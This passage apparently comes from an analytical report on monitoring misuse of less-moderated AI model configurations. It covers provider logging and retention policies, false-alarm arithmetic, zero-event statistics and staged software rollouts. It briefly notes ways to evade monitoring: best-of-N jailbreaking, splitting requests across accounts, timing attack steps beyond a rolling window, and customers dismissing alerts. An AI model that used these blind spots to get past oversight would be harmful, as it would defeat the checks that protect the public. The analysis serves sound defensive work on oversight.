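AWS might know that one deployment produced 400 responses labelled as malware in a week. It couldn't tell from the labels whether the customer was analysing malware or spreading it, and it could check the customer's explanation against the text only if the customer had kept logs and agreed to share them. AWS doesn't explain whether it adjusts the monitoring for approved customers. Without an adjustment, the classifiers will keep flagging the content that AWS approved.

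### What the limits add

An allowlist makes these records more useful because the provider already knows something about the customer. When a named company is flagged, the provider can compare the flag with the purpose the company gave when it applied, which makes it easier to interpret than a flag on an anonymous account. AWS requires such a purpose for the Nova settings. The comparison works only if the purpose is specific, because "security research" would fit almost any request about hacking.

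A provider can also contact approved customers more easily than other customers. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account, where they may go unread. A customer with relaxed Nova settings has usually dealt with an account manager, who could call them. A call would help most when someone has stolen the account, since the real customer would quickly say that it hadn't sent the requests. But a call would also let a dishonest customer know that the provider was suspicious.

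Tying the configuration to one deployment gives the provider a milder penalty than cutting off all of a customer's access. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to a single model or to Bedrock as a whole. A provider that can stop the less-moderated deployment alone can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake would do less damage.

Finally, a small group may send few enough requests for people to read many of them. At a minute each, reading 10,000 requests would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. If the service stores transcripts, reviewers could read a random sample of the requests that no classifier had flagged, which is the only way to learn from the transcripts what the classifier misses.

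### Ten cases in a million requests

At larger volumes, reviewers have to rely on classifiers, and even a good classifier mostly produces false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send one million requests, of which 10 are misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 9 cases of misuse and about 1,000 legitimate requests.

Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, 10 of them harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Reviewers receive about 1,009 flags, and only about one in 112 is for a harmful request. At five minutes a flag, one person would need about 84 hours to review them all.

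These numbers are invented, and the false-alarm rate is probably too low for a less-moderated configuration, because approved customers do legitimate work that looks harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests, a group that sends only 20,000 requests produces the same 1,000 false alarms, and much of the benefit of a small volume disappears.

A provider can use a customer's stated purpose to reduce the number of flags it reviews. Suppose that, in the original example, the provider sets aside every flag that fits this purpose, such as a malware flag on a firm that analyses malware. If nine in ten false alarms and three of the nine real cases fit, reviewers are left with 100 false alarms and 6 real cases, so about one flag in 18 is real.

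If the provider ignores flags that fit a customer's stated purpose, three real cases go unread. Those cases probably come from careful people, because a customer who plans to write malware has every reason to say that it analyses malware. The provider would do better to use the stated purpose to decide which flags to read first, and still sample the rest.

Account history can help even more. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account is responsible for all 10 harmful ones. The provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags. If false alarms fall at random, an innocent account has about a 0.015% chance of reaching three flags, so only one or two innocent accounts do, while the malicious account almost certainly does. Reviewers then have two or three accounts to examine instead of 1,009 requests.

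False alarms are concentrated in accounts whose normal work looks harmful. A security firm, for example, could reach three flags in a morning. The account's stated purpose helps the provider interpret those flags. Three malware flags from the firm are unremarkable, but three flags about biological weapons are worth a call.

An attacker can also defeat the three-flag rule by spreading the 10 requests over 10 accounts. An allowlist makes this harder, because the attacker would have to get 10 accounts approved or steal them.

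### Customers who don't want a record

Reviewers can do little of this without transcripts, and the customers who most need fewer filters often have good reasons to withhold their transcripts. A law firm might need a model to summarise evidence of violence, and a security company might ask about flaws its client hasn't fixed yet. Both may be barred from showing such material to another company's employees. Many such customers want zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs.

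Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves the application, it stops storing the customer's prompts and responses for review, and no employee reads them. Customers can check this in their Azure account, where the "ContentLogging" setting then appears as false.

Automated review may continue, with AI models checking prompts and responses. If it detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, and may ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid further limits. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but doesn't say by how much. The automated system can no longer pass difficult cases to a person, which could mean more missed abuse, more wrongly suspended customers, or both.

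The application also moves some of the work to the customer. In *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, Eight (2025) quoted the form, which has applicants promise "systems and measures" to ensure their use complies with Microsoft's code of conduct. Eight wanted to avoid having company data stored for up to 30 days, but didn't know what systems to describe. Such a vague promise gives Microsoft little assurance about what has replaced its own reviewers.

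### Anthropic's retention rule

Anthropic, by contrast, applies a 30-day retention rule to its most capable models on every platform that offers them. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to version 5.2.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A system that discards each prompt after checking it can't detect that the 300 are nearly identical. It could still count flags, as AWS does, but that helps only if the classifier flags the individual prompts.

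By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

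When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, the retained data stays with AWS, which doesn't share it with Anthropic. An attacker who used stolen accounts on both companies' platforms would therefore leave a partial record with each company, and neither describes a way to combine them.

Many regulated companies found the retention rule difficult to accept, so Anthropic made an interim exception. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check requests as they arrive. Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including for misuse. On Bedrock, the exception lasts until 31 December 2026.

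Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires retention, but Pogorelec reported in October that organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention could join on the same terms until a replacement was available. Some customers could therefore have both fewer blocks and fewer records, the combination that most reduces what Anthropic can learn, although they had to pass two separate checks first.

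### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. It is available only as a public beta for eligible customers. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) dates the beta's launch to 23 November. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords. When they find such signs, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies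 can't review the conversations. The customer's team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

This approach should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its access keys or if its AI agent has started breaking into other systems, and its own staff can best recognise what is normal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names several of the largest US banks among those that helped design the approach.

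The system should work much less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the organisation that caused it. A dishonest security team could report a real alert as a false alarm, and nobody at Anthropic could open the transcript to check. Limiting the system to eligible customers reduces this risk, but the person handling alerts at an honest company could still be dishonest. As Help Net Security notes, the customer also now has to staff the alert queue, and the false-alarm calculation applies to its staff as much as to Anthropic's.

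Anthropic doesn't publish the length of the rolling window either. If it were 30 days, a patient attacker who sent one step of a ten-step attack every 31 days would never have two steps in the window at once. The attack would take about nine months, however, and few criminals are likely to wait that long.

OpenAI was testing a similar system, "Private Safety Processing", with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it. It could use this signal to detect a problem in an account, but the signal would be less useful for working out how a new kind of misuse got past the safeguards.

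### The evidence each arrangement leaves

These arrangements leave very different evidence for anyone who later investigates misuse. The table omits exceptions for legal duties and for apparent child sexual abuse material.

| Arrangement | What remains | Who can read the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, standard monitoring | Prompts and responses stored for human review | Authorised Microsoft staff, after a flag |
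| Azure, modified monitoring | Probably the results of automated review | Nobody at Microsoft |
| Nova's relaxed settings on Bedrock | Classifier results | Only the customer, if it keeps logs |
| Fable and Mythos, standard retention | All prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, normally after a flag |
| Fable with zero data retention | Classifier results | Normally nobody at the provider |
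| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Conversations in the customer's storage, plus Safety Cases | The customer's staff |

The entry for Fable without retention is based on Anthropic's general description of these agreements. According to that description, Anthropic keeps safety classifier results and may store inputs and outputs when it needs them to combat misuse.

A provider that keeps only classifier results can count suspected misuse, but it can't correct the count later if the classifier turns out to have been wrong. If it also keeps transcripts, it can improve the classifier in May, run it again on traffic from late April, and find cases the earlier version missed.

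### What no log shows

Even a complete transcript doesn't show what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. If a model wrote the same phishing email for a security team and a criminal, a reviewer could not tell from the two transcripts which one led to a crime.

Providers have to rely on victims, police or other companies to learn about harm that occurs outside their platforms. Microsoft, for instance, runs a portal where people can report abuse of its Azure models. But a report helps only if the provider can connect it to an account, and the evidence may have been deleted by then. If a victim recognises a fraudulent email six weeks after it was generated, a provider that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days can no longer search for it.

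Providers also can't always tell from their logs who wrote a prompt, since everyone who uses a charity's chatbot may appear as one account. Microsoft has described a tool that looks for abusive individuals among a customer's users, but it works only if the customer's software attaches a user identifier to each request. The tool sends its report to the customer and is separate from Azure's own abuse monitoring. Without identifiers, Microsoft can't tell whether fifty harmful prompts came from one person or fifty, and it may suspend the charity for what a single visitor did.

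## How much misuse a small approved group can reveal

Suppose a provider gives 50 approved customers a less-moderated configuration, stores every transcript for three months and finds no misuse. Even if its reviewers never missed a case, the provider would know little about whether the next 5,000 customers would misuse the model. Fifty customers is a small sample, and the uncertainty that creates is easy to calculate. The provider also picked those 50 because they seemed unlikely to misuse the model, which is much harder to correct for.

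### The chance of seeing at least one case

Let p be the share of customers who would misuse the configuration, and n the number of customers the provider admits. A customer picked at random has a probability of 1 − p of behaving well. If customers act independently, the probability that all n behave well is (1 − p)^n. The provider sees at least one case whenever they don't all behave well, so the chance of that is:

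1 − (1 − p)^n

If one customer in 1,000 would misuse the model and the provider admits 200, the chance that at least one of them would misuse it is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, so about 82% of the time the provider would see no misuse.

| Share who would misuse it | 50 customers | 200 customers | 2,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 18% | 86% |
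| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |

These group sizes are realistic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 50 initial partners and about 150 more, and OpenAI's Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by the time of its subsidy. If one in 1,000 customers misuses a model, a provider needs about 3,000 customers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

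### What a quiet trial rules out

After a trial with no cases of misuse, the provider wants to know how high the misuse rate, p, could still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a trial of size n would have only a 5% chance of producing no cases, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

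If a developer sees no misuse among 50 approved customers, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the misuse rate. With 200 customers, the bound is about 1.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but seeing no cases among 50 customers doesn't rule out a rate of 5%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wanted every practising surgeon to know the rule, so that none would assume a technique was safe because it had not yet harmed a patient. A provider can easily make the same mistake by assuming its customers are safe because none has yet misused the model.

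The bound doesn't account for what the provider knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining that knowledge with the result. Suppose a provider initially considers misuse rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 equally likely. A trial of 200 customers would reveal no misuse 82% of the time at the higher rate and 98% of the time at the lower one. After such a result, the provider should lower its probability for the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.98), or about 46%.

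If the two possible misuse rates had been one in 50 and one in 1,000, the same trial would have lowered the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 2%. A small group can therefore provide good evidence against widespread misuse but very little evidence about rare misuse.

If the provider catches only half of the customers who misuse the model, it needs 6,000 customers instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing a case. The bound for 200 customers also doubles, to 3%.

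When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Time matters for AI customers too, since one who joined last week has had little opportunity for misuse. But if misuse depends mainly on who the customer is, observing the same customers for longer can't replace observing more of them. Fifty customers observed for five years add up to 3,000 customer-months, but n in the formula is still 50 and the bound is still 6%.

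*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 40 of the 200 customers are individual researchers, the bound for individuals is 7.5%. A provider that plans to open a tier to more individuals should use that figure instead of the 1.5% for the whole group.

### Why approved customers make the figures too optimistic

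The formula assumes that the early customers are a random sample of the people who will use the configuration later, but customers on an allowlist are chosen deliberately.

In the earlier vetting example, the check cut the odds that a customer was malicious by a factor of eight. Converting a bound for approved customers into one for all applicants reverses this by multiplying the odds by eight, so an upper bound of 1.5% among 200 approved customers becomes about 11% among applicants. A real provider doesn't know its own factor, because it never learns how many malicious applicants it approved. Later users may also include people who would never have applied.

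OpenAI said in April 2026 that more powerful or permissive capabilities need stronger vetting and monitoring. This is sensible for safety, but it means the customers who try the most permissive model are the least like the general public.

Approved customers also use the model differently. OpenAI limits its trusted access to approved internal users and workflows, and tells customers not to run public-facing applications from the same workspace. A public chatbot like the charity's in the vetting section would therefore not appear in the trial, although such chatbots might be common after a wider release.

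Approved customers know that the provider has their names and is watching, so someone who planned to misuse the model would have reason to wait until thousands of others had joined. Honest customers may also withhold information. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that outside auditors in a staged release could seem to risk their early access if they share unflattering results. A company that catches an employee misusing the model has a similar reason not to report it.

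Even an accurate misuse rate wouldn't settle whether a wider release is safe, because a single person can sometimes do severe harm. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If one customer in 1,000 misuses the model, a release to 100,000 customers would include about 100 misusers. The provider can weigh the harm against the benefits if all of them send spam, but if one attacks a power grid, legitimate use by the other roughly 99,900 customers does little to offset the damage. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a provider would need 300,000 customers with no cases of misuse, so it would have to release the configuration widely before it could know.

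### What carries over to a wider release

A small group is much better at finding faults that don't depend on anyone's intentions than at revealing misuse. One good example is often enough to show that a fault exists, and the provider can fix it without knowing how common it is.

False refusals are the clearest example of a problem that a small approved group can reveal. If one legitimate customer in 20 runs into a particular false refusal, a group of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one who does, and that customer has good reason to complain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company's limited preview, which began at the US government's request, was partly meant to show whether the safeguards let legitimate users finish normal work, as well as whether they constrained misuse.

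Classifier faults found in the approved group also carry over to a wider release, as they do between regions. So do unexpected uses, because approved customers will try things the designers never planned for.

A small approved group can also reveal accidental harm fairly well. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that models could attack real targets, even though the institute had no malicious intentions. In a milder example, users in an early preview of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, flagged sensitive and biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and check a fix. The bias came from the model, so trusted users could find it as easily as anyone else.

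These findings still depend on the work customers do. For example, fifty large software companies would probably never notice that a filter blocks advice on sexual health.

A provider can't use the number of deliberate misuse cases in an approved group to predict how many there will be among the public, because the rate depends on who has access, and vetting changes that. But if an approved customer does misuse the model, the provider can learn how they did it and look for the same method elsewhere.

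### What OpenAI learned from GPT‑2 and GPT‑3

OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a model that generates text, in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, so it released four versions in stages. Their sizes are measured in parameters, also called weights.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
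| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists "minimal evidence of misuse" as one of several reasons for releasing the two largest versions of GPT‑2. People could run GPT‑2 on their own computers, so OpenAI had no logs to check. Instead, it monitored public websites and forums, including some where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to have little technical skill.

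Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of evidence of misuse didn't rule it out, because state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. OpenAI may have had a reasonable chance of noticing misuse by amateurs but almost no chance of noticing it by professionals, who had the most resources and motivation. So the lack of evidence was informative mainly about amateurs.

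OpenAI's research partners studied how GPT‑2 could be misused by testing it themselves. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained the model on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. Researchers at Cornell University found that people considered hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and around 75% of the time for the two larger versions. These tests did not measure how many propagandists would try to use the model this way.

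OpenAI kept GPT‑3 on its own servers, which let it see much more of how people used the model. It began giving developers and researchers access in June 2020, starting with a private beta. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had since detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT‑3.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content, and had built its rules and detection systems around them. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. Real use had revealed kinds of misuse that OpenAI's research had missed or underestimated. But OpenAI didn't report how many people had used GPT‑3, so "hundreds of actors" can't be turned into a rate. It also didn't separate early users from later ones.

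OpenAI capped the length of GPT‑3's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tested longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the caps had little effect on violations. It came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

This was a sensible way to use a small group, but the result is less certain than it sounds. If few of those customers would have broken the rules, violations would have stayed low even without a cap. OpenAI didn't publish the numbers needed to check this.

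By March 2022, OpenAI had ended the waitlist for GPT‑3, after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It also said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

### Published misuse rates

Two months later, OpenAI published an approximate misuse rate for a restricted preview. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that trusted early users had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than about 0.015% of those downloaded or shared images, or fewer than about one in 6,700.

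This is a rate per image, but predicting how new customers will behave requires a rate per person. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations, which could have come from 450 people or from a handful. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* put the number of people with access in the low thousands. If there were 3,000, the share who broke the rules could have been between a fraction of 1% and 15%. OpenAI deactivated accounts over confirmed violations, so it could presumably have published the number of people who committed them too. It had asked users not to share realistic images that included faces, which probably lowered the rate.

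No provider appears to have published a misuse rate, per customer or per request, for an approved programme in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI described misuse monitoring and partner feedback in its trusted access programme but gave no count of misuse cases, nor did it give one when it announced the GPT‑5.6 Sol preview. Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, but didn't say whether anyone had misused the model.

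Providers publish individual cases of misuse from their general products. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a report in which OpenAI described banning ChatGPT accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. Such reports help identify what kinds of misuse occur, but they can't show whether vetting reduces misuse without a comparable figure for approved customers.

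This gap makes it hard to judge any allowlist from outside. A provider may have good figures and good reasons to withhold them, for example because a single case among 50 named partners could identify the customer. But even a short statement would help. If a provider reported no confirmed cases among 200 organisations in six months, and explained how much of the traffic its reviewers had read, readers could work out an upper bound on the rate of misuse and judge how far to trust it.

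Some programmes are probably large enough to give more useful figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. With 3,000 individuals, perfect monitoring and no cases of misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate would be 0.1%. That bound would apply only to similarly vetted people, but it would help in deciding whether to approve more of them.

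### Looking for misuse directly

When misuse is rare, a provider can learn faster by paying people to attempt it. Before the GPT‑5.6 preview, OpenAI hired outside experts to attack its safeguards. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts or situations.

Outsiders can still find weaknesses that a provider misses. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their report prompted the government concerns that led to the restrictions of 12 June, days after the model's launch. Thousands of honest customers might never have found it, because they would have had no reason to look.

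A bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a qualifying weakness, brings in people with a wider range of skills. For a less-moderated configuration, a provider could give bounty hunters access on an isolated network and pay them for getting past the non-configurable controls. Neither method measures how often real customers would misuse the model, since the testers are doing what the provider asked.

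A provider could estimate that rate by offering the configuration to a random sample of the people it plans to admit next. The trial would need tight controls, such as a low cap on requests, no internet access and full retention of transcripts. Random selection removes the bias that vetting creates, although people may behave differently under such controls. The trial would suit a configuration that allows profanity or violent fiction much better than one that allows working cyberattacks, because one bad participant could do serious damage with a cyberattack.

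*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests having a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This could widen the range of uses a trial covers, and it would make it harder for a provider to fill the trial with its safest or most valuable customers.

A provider can also use ordinary people's past conversations to preview how a new model will behave, without giving anyone new access. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. For GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with GPT‑5.5 from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each one, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the harassment policy.

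*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT‑5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in the rate of unwanted behaviour 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline made from challenging prompts. These figures cover categories where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Models that use tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other systems that also have to be realistic.

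A provider could replay the same kind of traffic through a less-moderated configuration to estimate how many more harmful answers ordinary users would get. But that traffic came from people talking to a model that refused more. Once people learn that a model will answer, some will ask for things they wouldn't have tried before.

### Weekly checks and rules fixed in advance

A provider can mislead itself with any kind of evidence if it waits for a favorable result before acting. Suppose monitoring finds an average of three cases a week, and the provider plans to widen access after the first week with none. If cases occur independently, each week has about a 5% chance of having no cases. The chance of at least one such week in 12 is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The provider could easily widen access because of one lucky week, after finding dozens of cases in earlier weeks.

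The provider's mistake is ignoring the bad weeks, not checking every week. If it keeps a running total from the first day, it can check as often as it likes while that total is zero, and 3/n remains a fair upper bound. Decision Science News simulated this kind of count with true defect rates of one, two and three in 1,000. When counting stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all of the upper bounds were above the true rate, so the rule was too cautious if anything.

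Repeated checks become a problem again once there are cases of misuse to count. A provider that compares the misuse rate with a limit every week, and acts the first time the rate falls below it, will often be responding to random variation. Software teams use sequential tests to account for repeated checks.

Checking many kinds of misuse at once also makes a false alarm more likely. In the GPT‑5.6 system card, OpenAI tested several categories for changes, using a threshold that gives a false alarm up to 10% of the time, and said it hadn't corrected for the number of tests. With ten independent tests at that threshold and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be as high as 65%. A provider that tracked ten kinds of misuse and announced the one that had fallen could therefore be reporting a chance result.

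A rule written before launch makes this harder to do. For instance, a provider could admit 3,000 customers, monitor each one for three months, and widen access only if it confirms no serious misuse. If one in 1,000 customers would seriously misuse the model in that time, and monitoring caught every case, the configuration would pass by luck only about 5% of the time.

Such a strict rule can also hold back a configuration the provider would consider safe enough. If the true rate were one in 10,000, at least one case would still turn up about 26% of the time. If the provider instead allowed one case and admitted about 4,750 customers, a configuration with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still pass about 5% of the time, but one with a rate of one in 10,000 would fail only about 8% of the time.

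A programme with 50 or 200 customers is too small for either version. It could instead base its conditions on things it can measure, such as how many attacks get past the classifiers in paid testing. Whatever the rule measures, the provider should define what counts as a case before launch, so that it can't decide later to exclude an awkward transcript.

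## Feature flags and canary releases in software

Software companies also release changes to small groups before larger ones, and several have published their rules for deciding when to continue. Their main tool is the feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen users without a new release.

### One rule, three limits

In pseudocode, a flag for a less-moderated configuration could look like this:

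```
function less_moderated_is_on(customer):
    if customer.id is not in approved_customers: return OFF
    if customer.country is not in allowed_countries: return OFF
    if hash(customer.id) mod 100 is 10 or more: return OFF
    return ON
```

The provider's software runs this rule whenever a request arrives. The check on the customer's ID is an allowlist, the check on the country is a region limit, and the check on the hash is a percentage rollout. A hash function turns the ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. "Mod 100" keeps the last two digits, which gives a result between 0 and 99. About 10% of customers get a result below 10.

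If 1,200 of 2,000 approved customers are in allowed countries, a 10% rollout would give the configuration to about 120 of them. Raising the rollout to 25% would increase that to about 300, including the original 120. Deleting the allowlist check would open the configuration to a random 10% of the public in those countries.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Gatekeeper, the system Facebook uses to release features in stages. Engineers combine checks such as the user's country, device and number of friends, or whether the user works for Facebook. Gatekeeper then turns the feature on for a set percentage of the users who pass. When the paper was published, Gatekeeper ran billions of checks a second.

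*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) calls a release to a random sample a canary release, and a release to a specific group, such as staff or beta testers, a "Champagne Brunch". By that definition, an AI provider's allowlist is a Champagne Brunch. Hodgson also expects a flag for releasing a new feature to last a week or two, whereas one that controls permissions can last for years. The code can be the same for both, so an outsider can't tell from a flag whether an allowlist is a rollout stage or a permanent access tier.

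### How a canary release works

Miners once carried canaries because dangerous gas affected the birds first. In software, the canary is the small part of a service that receives a change, and engineers compare it with the rest.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send it 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20). An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. AI providers have the same problem, since an overall misuse rate could hide a sharp rise among the few customers with a less-moderated configuration.

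If the canary's error rate differs too much from the rest of the service, Google's engineers pause the release and either reverse it or investigate; otherwise, they continue. There is no universal threshold, because stricter limits catch more bad releases but also stop more good ones. Google advises comparing both groups over the same period, since people may use a service differently at weekends, and tracking no more than about a dozen measures.

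Davidovich and Chamley write in *Canary analysis* that Waze, a navigation app, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovich works for Waze, so the estimate is not independent.

### When to widen a release

LinkedIn runs more than 5,000 experiments a year and found that its staff were expanding them to more users inefficiently. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that staff used over 300 different sequences of rollout percentages in 2015. Staff typically spent about as long at 5% as at 50%, although a small stage is meant to limit harm and a 50% stage to measure the effect.

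The company now uses a standard set of steps, shown here alongside Facebook's.

| Type of change | Who or what receives it | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| New feature at Facebook | Its developers; 1%, 10% and 100% of employees; 5% of users in one region; 1%, 10% and 100% of users worldwide | Successful internal testing before outside users receive it |
| Configuration change at Facebook | 20 servers; a cluster of thousands; all servers | Chosen measures, such as how often users click, stay within set limits |
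| Experiment at LinkedIn | 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with some steps skipped; all users | Tolerable risk up to 50%, then a week at 50% without significant harm |

Facebook applies all three limits from the pseudocode to a new feature. It releases the feature first to selected people, then in one region, and finally to percentages of all users.

For the steps up to 50%, LinkedIn calculates risk as:

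size of the effect × share of traffic the change can affect × share of users who receive it

Suppose a change shifts a measure by 4% and can affect half of LinkedIn's traffic. Releasing the change to 25% of users carries a risk of 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.5%. At 50% of users, the risk is 1%. If the team responsible for that measure tolerates a risk of up to 0.5%, the change can go to 25% of users but not to 50%.

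LinkedIn counts large improvements as risk too, because some have turned out to be bad. It also sets a minimum value for each of the two shares, so that a very harmful change doesn't look safe just because it reaches few people.

The size of the effect is uncertain at first, so LinkedIn's software updates its estimate daily. It recommends continuing the rollout once the probability that the risk is tolerable exceeds about 83%, and stopping once the probability that the risk is too high exceeds about 99%. Xu and colleagues accept up to a 20% chance of continuing wrongly but only a 1% chance of stopping wrongly, because LinkedIn can find bad changes quickly. If neither threshold is met within seven days, the software recommends continuing.

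LinkedIn waits at 50% because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. If a share q of users receives the change, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 when q is 50% and about 21 when q is 5%. A 5% stage therefore needs roughly five times as much total traffic for the same precision. A full week of data also includes weekend use and people who visit only occasionally.

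To test the rule, Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments. The software let 71% reach the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the actual time, and stopped the other 29% earlier. But every experiment in the sample had run at 50% for at least a week, so the replay left out any that staff had stopped before then. The 29% may also include changes that worked very well.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

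A flag can become dangerous years after its creators stop using it. In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings, describes the incident.

Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, Power Peg would no longer stop when it should.

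In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag to activate it. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. That server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the emergency, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made the problem worse because Power Peg was still on those servers.

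Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013). An AI provider could make a similar mistake by reusing an old beta test's flag to turn on a less-moderated configuration. Any customer still on the beta's list would receive the configuration without approval.

### The 2025 outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

On 29 May 2025 Google added new checks to Service Control, the system that applies Google Cloud's usage limits and policies, and released the code one region at a time. Part of the code was faulty, but it never ran during this rollout because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it, Google explained in a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

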